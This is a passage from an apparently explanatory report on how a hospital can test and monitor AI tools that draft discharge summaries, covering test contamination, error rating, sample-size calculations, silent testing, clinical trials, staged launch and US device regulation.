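For the difficult set, the hospital could choose patients who take weekly methotrexate, stays with several ward transfers, and scan reports that mention an unrelated finding. Staff can also create simulated cases by editing real records. They might delete a patient's last kidney test and check whether the draft reads "not found in the record", or add a clinic letter with an old dose. When Wind and colleagues added one distracting sentence to the clinician's evidence, accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but high-risk errors rose from 2.6% to 3.5%.

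### Keeping test cases out of development

Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when test material reaches the model or its developers before the test. The score then overstates how well the system will handle a new patient.

Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To see how leakage would affect scores, they trained one model on the public cases and put the public answers in another model's prompt. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed this gap, and their scores on the two sets were closely correlated (0.95).

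The hospital's own records are unlikely to be in a public model's training data, but they can still reveal the answers to the test. A past patient's file may already contain the summary that the doctor signed, or a later letter that mentions the nodule, and the tool could copy from these. To prevent this, testers should give it only the documents that existed when the doctor would have asked for a draft. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the hospital's records, each patient's stays should all go into the same set, either training or test.

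Developers can also fit a tool to the test cases by repeatedly adjusting it on them. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments with GPT-4, each producing notes from 25 mock consultations with a GP. The researchers compared different prompts on the same consultations and kept the changes that helped. One series of changes cut the number of major omissions from 61 to none. Some of that gain may be specific to those consultations, and measuring how much would require testing on new ones.

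The hospital should use its final test set only once. If the tool fails and the supplier repairs it, the failed cases become part of the development data, and the next test needs a new sample.

Before it sees any results, the hospital should also write down how many drafts it will test, what counts as a serious error, who settles disagreements and how many errors it will accept. Zhao and colleagues likewise set their questions, prompts and scoring in advance. Without written rules, staff who want the tool could be tempted to reclassify a serious error as minor.

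### Rating the errors

Asgari and colleagues' rating method would also suit discharge summaries. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked unsupported statements as fabrications. They also checked every sentence of the transcript for relevant information missing from the note, because checking the note alone could not reliably reveal omissions. They rated an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

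That study uses "major" more broadly than this report uses "serious error", which requires the possibility of severe harm. For example, a needless blood test changes a patient's management but rarely causes severe harm. The hospital should give its raters examples of errors that count as serious and errors that don't. The raters should also record the passage in the patient's file that proves each error, so someone else can check their decision.

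In the NOHARM study, three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9 for its balance of benefit and harm. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, counted as a severe error. Unless all three physicians agreed on the severe rating, the researchers lowered it by one level. This limits the influence of one unusually strict physician, but it can hide a danger that only one of them recognised. An acceptance test with two raters would be safer if it treated an error as severe whenever either rater did, until a third clinician had examined it.

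The hospital also has to measure how well its raters agree. Simple percentages are misleading when errors are rare. Suppose that two clinicians each check 2,400 drafts and each flag 12 with a serious error, but only six drafts appear on both lists. They disagree about 12 drafts, so they agree on 99.5% of them. Most of that agreement would occur by chance, because both pass nearly every draft. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

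kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = (0.005 × 0.005) + (0.995 × 0.995) = 0.99005

kappa = (0.995 − 0.99005) ÷ (1 − 0.99005) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the NOHARM study, physicians who compared AI answers with the rating list averaged 0.78. In Zhao and colleagues' study, individual physicians scored 0.48 to 0.69 when judging whether a system had applied evidence correctly. If the hospital's kappa is low, its definition of a serious error may be too vague, or its raters may be missing errors.

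Automated scoring would be cheaper, but Deschepper points out in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* that many automated measures fail to capture clinical relevance and safety. For example, some measures count the words a draft shares with a doctor's version, so a draft with methotrexate "once a day" instead of "once a week" would score almost perfectly.

Language models did better as graders in the NOHARM study and Zhao and colleagues' study, agreeing with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. However, physicians had already written or rated the marking criteria for each case. The hospital has no such criteria for its past stays, and the automated checkers described earlier missed most omissions when they worked without criteria.

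### Repeated runs and reworded records

A language model may produce different drafts from the same record. If it makes a serious error in one out of ten runs for a particular patient, a single test run has a 10% chance of revealing the error, and ten runs have a 65% chance. Asgari and colleagues chose settings that make the model's output as repeatable as possible. The hospital should test with the settings it will use on the wards.

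Asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer doesn't remove many errors. Wind and colleagues tried this with eight models, mostly using 20 answers per question. Average rates of high-risk error changed by at most half a percentage point, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes.

Testers should also change details that ought to make no difference. Specialists approved ten variants of each of the 100 NOHARM cases, for example by adding a past illness that didn't affect the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants. In a record like Mrs Ellis's, testers could change "once a week" to "every Monday" or reorder the notes.

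The product may also behave differently on the screen that doctors use than through a direct software connection. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both by hand and through such a connection, and the results by hand were always worse. They ran the two kinds of test at different times, which may explain some of the difference.

Repeated runs and variants add less information than the same number of new patients. If a tool handles one version of a case badly, it will probably handle the others badly too. Statisticians adjust for this with the correlation between versions of the same case:

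effective number of cases = total runs ÷ (1 + (versions per case − 1) × correlation)

NOHARM has 11 versions of each of its 100 cases, and Wu and colleagues report correlations between 0.5 and 0.85:

1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 183

1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.85) = 116

The 1,100 tasks therefore provide about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated cases. Running 240 past stays ten times each would not give the hospital a sample of 2,400.

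### Published error rates for AI summaries

Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained a fabrication, and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. These rates are low, but a GP acts on a whole note, so the last column converts them to errors per note, using the study's total of 450 notes.

| | Rate by sentence | Major errors | Major errors per note |
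|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 286 | 0.64 |

The notes contained 370 major errors in total, or about four for every five notes. This average includes prompts that worked badly. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, and major fabrications rose to 25 from four under an earlier prompt. One of the two best prompts produced one major fabrication and ten major omissions in 25 notes. The other produced two major fabrications and no major omissions.

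Asgari and colleagues concluded that their lowest error rates were below published rates for notes written by people. The published rates came from a different study, whose reviewers may have counted errors differently. Asgari and colleagues work for Tortus, a company that sells a scribe. They tested only GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Their method of checking will be more useful to a hospital than their error rates.

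The definition of an error can change the result even more than the unit. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, while 42% contained a fabrication and 47% an omission. Only three errors scored 4 or more out of 7 for potential harm, where 4 means potential for permanent harm. A supplier could accurately report either that 67% of the summaries contained an error or that at most 3% contained a dangerous one.

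Published studies seldom report the figure a hospital needs. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which only one analysed the risks to patients and two tested the system on data from another institution. It also cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so it isn't comparable with a rate per document.

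### Comparing drafts with doctors' summaries

The hospital should rate its own doctors' summaries the same way it rates the AI drafts. Researchers at Stony Brook University compared AI-generated and human-written summaries of 60 internal medicine stays of 7 to 21 days. Hospital doctors and primary care physicians assessed both versions and preferred the AI one for 95% of the stays, according to HeadTopics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook*.

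UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* reports that the AI summaries also scored higher for accuracy and completeness. Both kinds of summary contained errors, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how severe those errors were or how likely they were to cause harm. The researchers still want physicians to check every draft.

The preference is strong evidence that doctors found the AI summaries more useful, but the study was too small to show that they are as safe. If serious errors occur in one summary in 400, the expected number in 60 summaries is 0.15. Most samples of that size would contain none, even if the error rate were twice as high. The study also covered only long stays, so it would have excluded Mrs Ellis, who went home on the sixth day. Doctors have the most to summarise after long stays, and software may help most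 there.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to AI. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, reviewers of 100 stays in San Francisco had no overall preference between the physicians' summaries and the AI versions. The AI versions were more likely to contain errors, though the reviewers rated the potential harm as low. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study used GPT-4 and covered stays of three to six days, and the 22 physicians who reviewed the summaries didn't know who had written each one. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.50 out of 5 for safety and AI notes scored 4.06. Newer models may explain the better results at Stony Brook, but the documents and the patients also differed.

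In its own comparison, the hospital should present both versions in the same layout and in random order so that raters can't easily tell which is which. Doctors may also include facts that they learned by phone and never entered in the record. A rater who sees only the record would mark these as fabrications, so raters should put statements they can't find in the record in a separate category until someone has asked the ward.

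A weak comparison can make any tool look good. Wu and colleagues calculated that giving no advice could cause severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested. Without the tool, a doctor at the hospital would write the summary, so the tool has to meet that higher standard.

### How many drafts to test

With a catch rate of 60%, the hospital can accept serious errors in no more than 0.125% of drafts if it is to release at most 10 a year. Suppose it tests *n* independent, randomly chosen drafts and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, each draft has a probability of 1 − *p* of being free of them, so:

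chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true error rate were any higher, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0

For a small error rate, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p = 3 ÷ n

To show that the rate is below 0.125%, the hospital needs 3 ÷ 0.00125 = 2,400 drafts without a serious error. The same rule puts Asgari and colleagues' best result in perspective. A prompt that produced no major omissions in 25 notes could still produce one in up to about 11% of notes. (The shortcut gives 12%, because it is less exact for small samples.)

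If the test finds one error, the limit is the error rate at which the chance of finding one error or none falls to 5%. The numerator rises from 3 to about 4.74, so the required sample grows proportionally.

| Serious errors found | Upper 95% limit | Drafts needed to show a rate below 0.125% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 2,400 |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ n | About 3,800 |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ n | About 5,040 |

The hospital has to choose one of these rows before the test. If it planned to test 2,400 drafts but could test 1,400 more after finding one error, to try to pass under the second row, a tool whose true error rate is exactly 0.125% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

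A good tool can also fail. If its true error rate is 0.0625%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing 2,400 drafts without a serious error. More good tools would pass a larger test that allows a few errors. The hospital's tool, with its fixed rules, makes serious errors in an assumed 0.25% of drafts, or about six in 2,400, so it would almost certainly fail. It should fail, because doctors who catch 60% of these errors would still miss 20 a year.

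If two clinicians each spend ten minutes comparing a draft with the record, reviewing 2,400 drafts takes 800 hours in total, nearly as much as the 1,000 hours the hospital allows for a year of routine review. A smaller test can still expose a bad tool quickly. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Missed errors and unrepresentative samples

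The calculation assumes that the raters find every serious error. If they find only some of them, the limit becomes:

upper limit = 3 ÷ (n × share of errors found)

If raters find only half of the errors, 2,400 drafts in which they find none show only that the error rate is below 0.25%. The hospital would need 4,800 such drafts to show that the rate is below 0.125%. It can measure the share of errors that raters find by planting known errors in some test drafts, but it must leave those drafts out of the count.

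Two raters' lists also give a rough estimate. In the earlier example, each clinician found 12 faulty drafts and six appeared on both lists. If a third clinician confirms all the errors, each rater found half of what the other found, which suggests that each finds about half of all errors. The estimated total is then:

12 × 12 ÷ 6 = 24

Together the two raters found 18 faulty drafts, so both missed about six others. The true number is probably higher, because the raters' misses are unlikely to be independent.

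A large sample doesn't help if it leaves out the difficult patients. Suppose that a fifth of the hospital's stays last a week or more, and that the tool makes serious errors in 0.75% of those drafts and 0.05% of the others:

0.2 × 0.75% + 0.8 × 0.05% = 0.19%

The overall rate is above the limit of 0.125%. But if the hospital tested the tool on 2,400 stays that were all short, it would have a 30% chance of finding no errors and approving the tool. With a random sample of the same size from all stays, the chance would be about 1%.

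The same problem affects smaller groups within a random sample. If 240 of the 2,400 drafts concern patients with kidney disease and none contains a serious error, the upper limit for those patients is 3 ÷ 240, or 1.25%, ten times the hospital's limit. The hospital should report results by age, sex, ethnicity, language and major illness, with the number of patients and the upper limit for each group. If a group is too small to test properly, the hospital can add past stays from that group and weight the results so that the overall rate still reflects the hospital's usual mix of patients.

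Even a representative sample of past stays may be easier for the tool than current stays. On the day a patient goes home, some test results are still pending and some notes are unfinished. An archived record may include text that staff added later. Testers can remove these late entries if the system stored the time of each one. If it didn't, only a test on live cases can show how the tool handles an incomplete record.

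## Silent testing, clinical trials and staged launch

Tests on past hospital stays can't show how a tool handles unfinished records, how doctors use its drafts or what happens to patients afterwards. A hospital can learn these things in steps. Silent testing runs the tool on live data, a supervised pilot has doctors review the drafts, a randomised trial measures effects on care, and a staged launch produces enough cases to reveal rare events. Every step after silent testing exposes more patients to the tool's mistakes, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible in the early steps.

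### Silent testing on live records

In silent testing, the tool drafts a summary for each patient who goes home, but the ward's doctors can't see the draft and write their own summaries as usual. Testers then compare each draft with the record as it stood when the tool read it. At about 55 discharges a day, the hypothetical hospital would collect 2,400 drafts in just over six weeks.

Live records can be incomplete, and the connection to the prescribing system may be down on the morning Mrs Ellis goes home. The tool should produce no draft when the connection is down, and testers can count how often the connection fails and how often the tool produces a draft anyway. Doctors are also writing summaries for the same patients on the same days, so testers can use those summaries to see how often current practice goes wrong.

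The hospital needs a plan for any danger the test uncovers. Someone has to compare the stored drafts with the doctors' own summaries within a day or so and phone the ward if a patient is at risk. If a draft mentions a lung nodule that the doctor's summary left out, for example, the testers can't wait six weeks to report it.

### How users change the result

Silent testing can't show what people will do with a model's drafts, because nobody acts on them during the test. The gap between a model's performance and its users' can be very large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study, run from Oxford, that measured this gap with 1,298 adults in the UK.

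Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants used one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had another language model play the patient.

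| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a language model chose the right course of action about as often as people who didn't. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one.

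Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. Across all the conversations, each model mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, but users often left it out of their final answer. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

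Exam scores didn't predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. How well simulated patients named the conditions in a scenario was also unrelated to how well real people did.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024. Current models are far stronger and may ask patients better questions, so nobody should apply these percentages to a product on sale today. Bean and colleagues expect newer and specialised models to score higher on medical tests, but they consider it unclear whether users would do better too. A supplier of a patient-facing tool, such as an insulin adviser, therefore has to test it with real patients. The discharge tool reads the record, so nobody has to describe the patient to it, but a doctor still has to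 take the right information from the screen.

### A supervised pilot at Stanford

In a supervised pilot, a few doctors use the tool on real patients while the hospital records what they do. Stanford ran one on a task very similar to the discharge tool's, and published it in *JAMA Network Open*. Every night for ten weeks in 2025, a system called MedAgentBrief drafted an account of each patient's hospital stay from the admission and daily progress notes. It then cross-checked the draft, added citations and emailed it to the doctor, who could use or ignore it. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that 11 doctors received 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges, and used the AI's text in 57% of them.

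The doctors gave safety feedback on 100 drafts. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%. They judged that 88 of the drafts could not have caused harm even if left unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Two independent investigators later decided that this draft posed no risk. Nobody reported a draft that could cause severe harm.

This is encouraging about common errors but provides little evidence about rare ones. By the 3/n rule, 100 drafts without a severe problem are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or 600 drafts a year at the hypothetical hospital. If a tool makes a serious error in 1% of drafts, a sample of 100 will contain no such errors 37% of the time. At one in 400, the rate the hospital assumes for its own tool, this rises to 78%.

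The rated drafts weren't a random sample either. Doctors gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use, so the sample leaves out most of the unused drafts, some of which they may have rejected for being bad. The researchers wrote that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". But the feedback contains only omissions that a doctor identified, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

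Doctors' estimates of the time they saved were unreliable. Nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, although a summary had typically taken them 10.7 minutes before the pilot. The measured time fell to 7.8 minutes, but the 2.9-minute difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The average exhaustion score improved from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, though scores got worse for two of the ten doctors who answered the survey. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tool.

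The hypothetical hospital should use its own pilot to measure the catch rate. It can plant known errors in some drafts, provided the software holds those summaries until a second person has confirmed that the error is gone. If doctors catch 32 of 40 planted errors, that is the 80% the hospital needs, but the true rate could be from 64% to 91%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. The hospital would have to tell its doctors that planted errors exist, so they may read more carefully during the pilot than they will a year later.

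### Randomised trials of visit notes

A randomised trial adds a fair comparison group. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a trial from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties used one of two scribes or carried on as usual for two months. Physicians who used the Nabla scribe cut their average writing time by 41 seconds a note, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, according to 24x7. But physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds. The scribe itself therefore saved about 23 seconds a note, little more than half of what a before-and-after comparison would have suggested.

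A trial led from the University of Wisconsin found a larger time saving. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves of 22. In this design, called a stepped wedge, everyone eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day without loss of note quality. Clinicians were less exhausted, but their sense of professional fulfilment didn't rise significantly. Afshar and Baumann (2026) disclose in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the vendor provided no funding.

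Larger comparisons without random assignment also show small time savings. Mass General Brigham reports one that compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. Rebecca Mishuris, the health system's chief health information officer, thinks the time saved was too small to fully explain changes in burnout.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a systematic review, found 13 studies of how scribes affect workload and burnout. It judged two randomised trials, including UCLA's, the best of them, but still rated the certainty of the evidence as limited. Two products dominate the research, and a new study could plausibly find no effect on burnout. The trials also provide more evidence about clinicians than about patients. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*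 reports that the researchers want longer studies at several institutions to measure the quality, cost and experience of care.

### Patients' outcomes in Kenya

The best evidence on patients comes from a trial in 16 primary care clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma. The tool used GPT-4o to read what the clinician typed into the record and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice where it detected a problem. Clinicians could ignore its output. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

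The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Independent doctors, who did not know whether the clinician had used AI, decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
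| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw percentage of treatment failures was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result probably reversed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with AI and 24 without, and another contributed 90 with AI and 585 without. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

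This range includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the two kinds of care are equally safe. To show that a tool is no worse than usual care, researchers decide before the trial starts what increase in harm they would accept at most, then check that the whole range lies below that limit. Agweyu and colleagues set no such limit. They planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%.

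The result for treatment failure is still fairly reassuring, because a large increase is unlikely. The result for death and hospital admission is much less certain. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might cut the odds of these events by 70% or almost double them.

A standard formula shows why a clear answer would take a much larger trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs:

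patients per group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the event in the two groups. If the true rates of death or admission were 0.4% and 0.3%:

7.84 × (0.003984 + 0.002991) ÷ 0.001² = about 54,700

The trial would need about 109,000 patients in all, or more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Two independent academics who ran simulations for the project also estimated that it would need more than 100,000, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

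The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* and the paper's abstract both call the tool safe. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious events to the tool, but in the paper's discussion Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety.

The tool did improve the clinicians' documented work. Independent doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully and 57% in part, and the reviewers thought the decision to follow or not was justified in only 28% of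 cases. Clinicians not taking good advice may be one reason why better notes and plans didn't produce clearly better outcomes.

Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would elsewhere. It also used GPT-4o, which is an old model. The trial provides little evidence about the discharge tool, which has a different task, but it gives an idea of how large a study is needed to support a claim about patient outcomes.

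### Utah's staged removal of review

A staged launch starts with few patients and close checks. It collects data on rare events during ordinary use, because no hospital will run a trial of 100,000 patients before it installs a drafting tool. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot with Doctronic, which began in January 2026, goes further by removing, in stages, the requirement that a doctor approve renewals in advance.

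The pilot runs for 12 months in three phases, according to Healthesystems. Doctronic must send the state a monthly report of the requests, the renewals it accepted and denied, and the doctors' decisions. Doctors approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and review them afterwards for the next 1,000, though accounts differ on whether they will check all of the second group.

Sources also disagree on what the 250 refers to. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, not the first 250 patients overall. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, puts the number of drugs at 192. If doctors reviewed only 250 patients overall and each patient renewed one drug, they would see an average of 1.3 renewals per drug, far too few to find a fault in how the software handles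 a particular drug.

The early agreement rate of 91% is less reassuring once doctors review renewals only afterwards. If the software again recommended renewal in 72% of cases and each of the 1,000 second-phase patients made one request, it would renew 720 prescriptions, and doctors would disagree with about 65 that had already reached the pharmacy. Many of these disagreements may be minor. The 91% also comes from Doctronic's own doctors, though Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewal among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the true rate could still be as high as one in 400. A count of patients therefore isn't enough to decide when to relax review. The state could also require a safety result, such as a maximum rate of dangerous renewals in each class of drugs.

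### Stopping rules and sampled checks

Before launching a tool, a hospital should decide what would make it switch the tool off. Once staff rely on the tool's drafts, they will explain away a month of poor results. In Kenya, an independent board reviewed the trial's safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending it. Researchers had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours of learning of them.

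The hypothetical hospital could start on one ward and add others every few months under rules like these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A released error causes severe harm | Switch the tool off on every ward the same day |
| The tool drafts a summary for a child, or from a record that failed to load | Switch it off until the supplier has fixed and retested it |
| A quarter's sample of released summaries contains two serious errors | Add no new wards, and have a second doctor check every draft |
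| Doctors catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Allow more time for review, then measure again |

By the hospital's earlier estimate, the tool saves 333 hours a year after subtracting review time, so switching it off for a day would add less than an hour of work across all the doctors.

The third rule needs a sample large enough to detect when a hospital is releasing too many errors. Suppose a clinician checks 600 randomly chosen released summaries each quarter against the records and finds every serious error in them. If the hospital is at its limit of 10 released errors a year, the sample will contain 0.3 on average, and the clinician will find two or more in only about 4% of quarters. If it is releasing 40 a year, the clinician will find two or more in 34% of quarters. The rule would then take about nine months on average to trigger, by which time about 30 errors would have reached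 GPs.

Random sampling is therefore slow to detect rare errors. The hospital can get earlier warnings by also checking every summary for patients on weekly methotrexate and tracking figures that change sooner, such as the share of drafts doctors reject. GPs can also report mistakes if the summary includes a number to call.

At ten minutes per summary, checking just the random samples takes 400 hours a year, more than the 333 hours the tool saves. The hospital could check fewer summaries after a good first year, but it shouldn't expect to save doctors' time before then.

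Reviewers also need a common scale. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. Physicians rated 356 of these notes (4.7%) for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The hospital could use a similar form, but the doctor who signed a summary shouldn't also rate it, because they would probably miss the same errors again.

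### Retesting after a model update

When a supplier changes the model, the earlier error rates apply to a version the hospital no longer uses. A full test on 2,400 drafts takes 800 hours, so the hospital can't repeat it every time the supplier makes a small change. The contract should require notice of every update and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

The hospital can check an update with less work by running both versions on the same live records and hiding the new version's drafts. Two weeks would produce about 770 pairs of drafts. Software can pick out the pairs that differ in a medicine, a test result or a follow-up, so clinicians check only those against the record. The hospital should also run the old version twice on the same records to see how much its drafts vary without an update. The comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make,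 but the hospital has already estimated how common those are.

The set of rare and difficult cases and the planted errors are also worth rerunning after every update. A new model may write more smoothly and make its mistakes harder to see. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of them, even if the drafts contained no more errors than before.

Automated checks can reduce the work of human review. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, from the Stanford project, proposes a panel of language models for continuous monitoring and reports that the panel can reliably reproduce experts' fact-checking judgements. Its score measures whether facts are present in a summary, so it covers omissions, which other automated checkers mostly miss. A hospital would have to confirm the panel's agreement with experts on its own records before letting it replace any human checks.

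### Matching evidence to risk

The amount of evidence a tool needs depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the tool acts, which are the two axes of the FDA's chart. The minimums below are suggestions, not regulatory requirements.

| Level of risk | Example | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited harm, clinician reviews each output | Drafting appointment letters | Test on past cases and a short silent test | Occasional sampled checks |
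| Severe harm possible, clinician can check each output against a record | Discharge drafter | Large test on past cases, silent test, and a pilot that measures the catch rate | Launch ward by ward, with regular samples and stopping rules |
| Severe harm possible, clinician may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer | Question-answering tool | As for the discharge drafter, plus a randomised trial of clinicians' decisions that includes some wrong answers | Regular samples, and follow-up of patients' outcomes |
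| Severe harm possible, nobody reviews the output before it takes effect | Insulin adviser, automatic renewals | As for the discharge drafter, plus tests with real patients and a randomised trial with a preset margin for harm | Remove review in steps that depend on results, with independent monitoring |

People disagree about how much of this evidence can wait until after launch. Majid Afshar, who led the Wisconsin trial, told UW Health that ambient AI needs clinical trials just as a new drug does. The Stanford researchers complain that vendors often put speed before validation, and want evidence of safety before anyone tries to show benefits at scale. Utah's medical board went further and called for the renewal pilot to be suspended.

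Supporters of early launch argue that waiting can harm patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful, and notes that a shortage of clinicians and the cost of care can keep patients from renewing drugs they need. Proposals in Britain to authorise AI systems in stages would also allow some evidence to be gathered while the systems are in use.

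The Kenyan trial supports part of each argument. Its sample of more than 9,000 patients was too small to measure rare harms, so some evidence can only come from wide use, but that doesn't justify delaying what a hospital can measure sooner. The hypothetical hospital can use six weeks of silent testing to learn how often its drafts contain a serious error, and a pilot with 200 planted errors to learn roughly how many such errors its doctors catch. Launching without those two figures would expose patients to a risk the hospital could have measured first.

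## What regulators require and who is responsible

In Britain, a supplier can sell a hospital a tool that drafts discharge summaries without telling any regulator how often the tool makes a serious error, or how many of those errors doctors catch. Tools that draft text for a clinician to review often fall outside medical device law because they don't count as medical devices.

The documents on this subject differ in legal force. Laws bind companies and hospitals. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law, and a company that departs from it risks a dispute with the regulator. Proposals are not binding until a legislature or regulator adopts them.

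### Device status in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency gives its reading of that exclusion. This guidance replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To escape device regulation, software has to meet all four conditions in the Act:

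- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition (reproduced in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*) gives makers of question-answering tools a legal reason to show their sources. But it concerns whether the software is meant to let doctors check the basis for its answers, and doctors may not actually do so.

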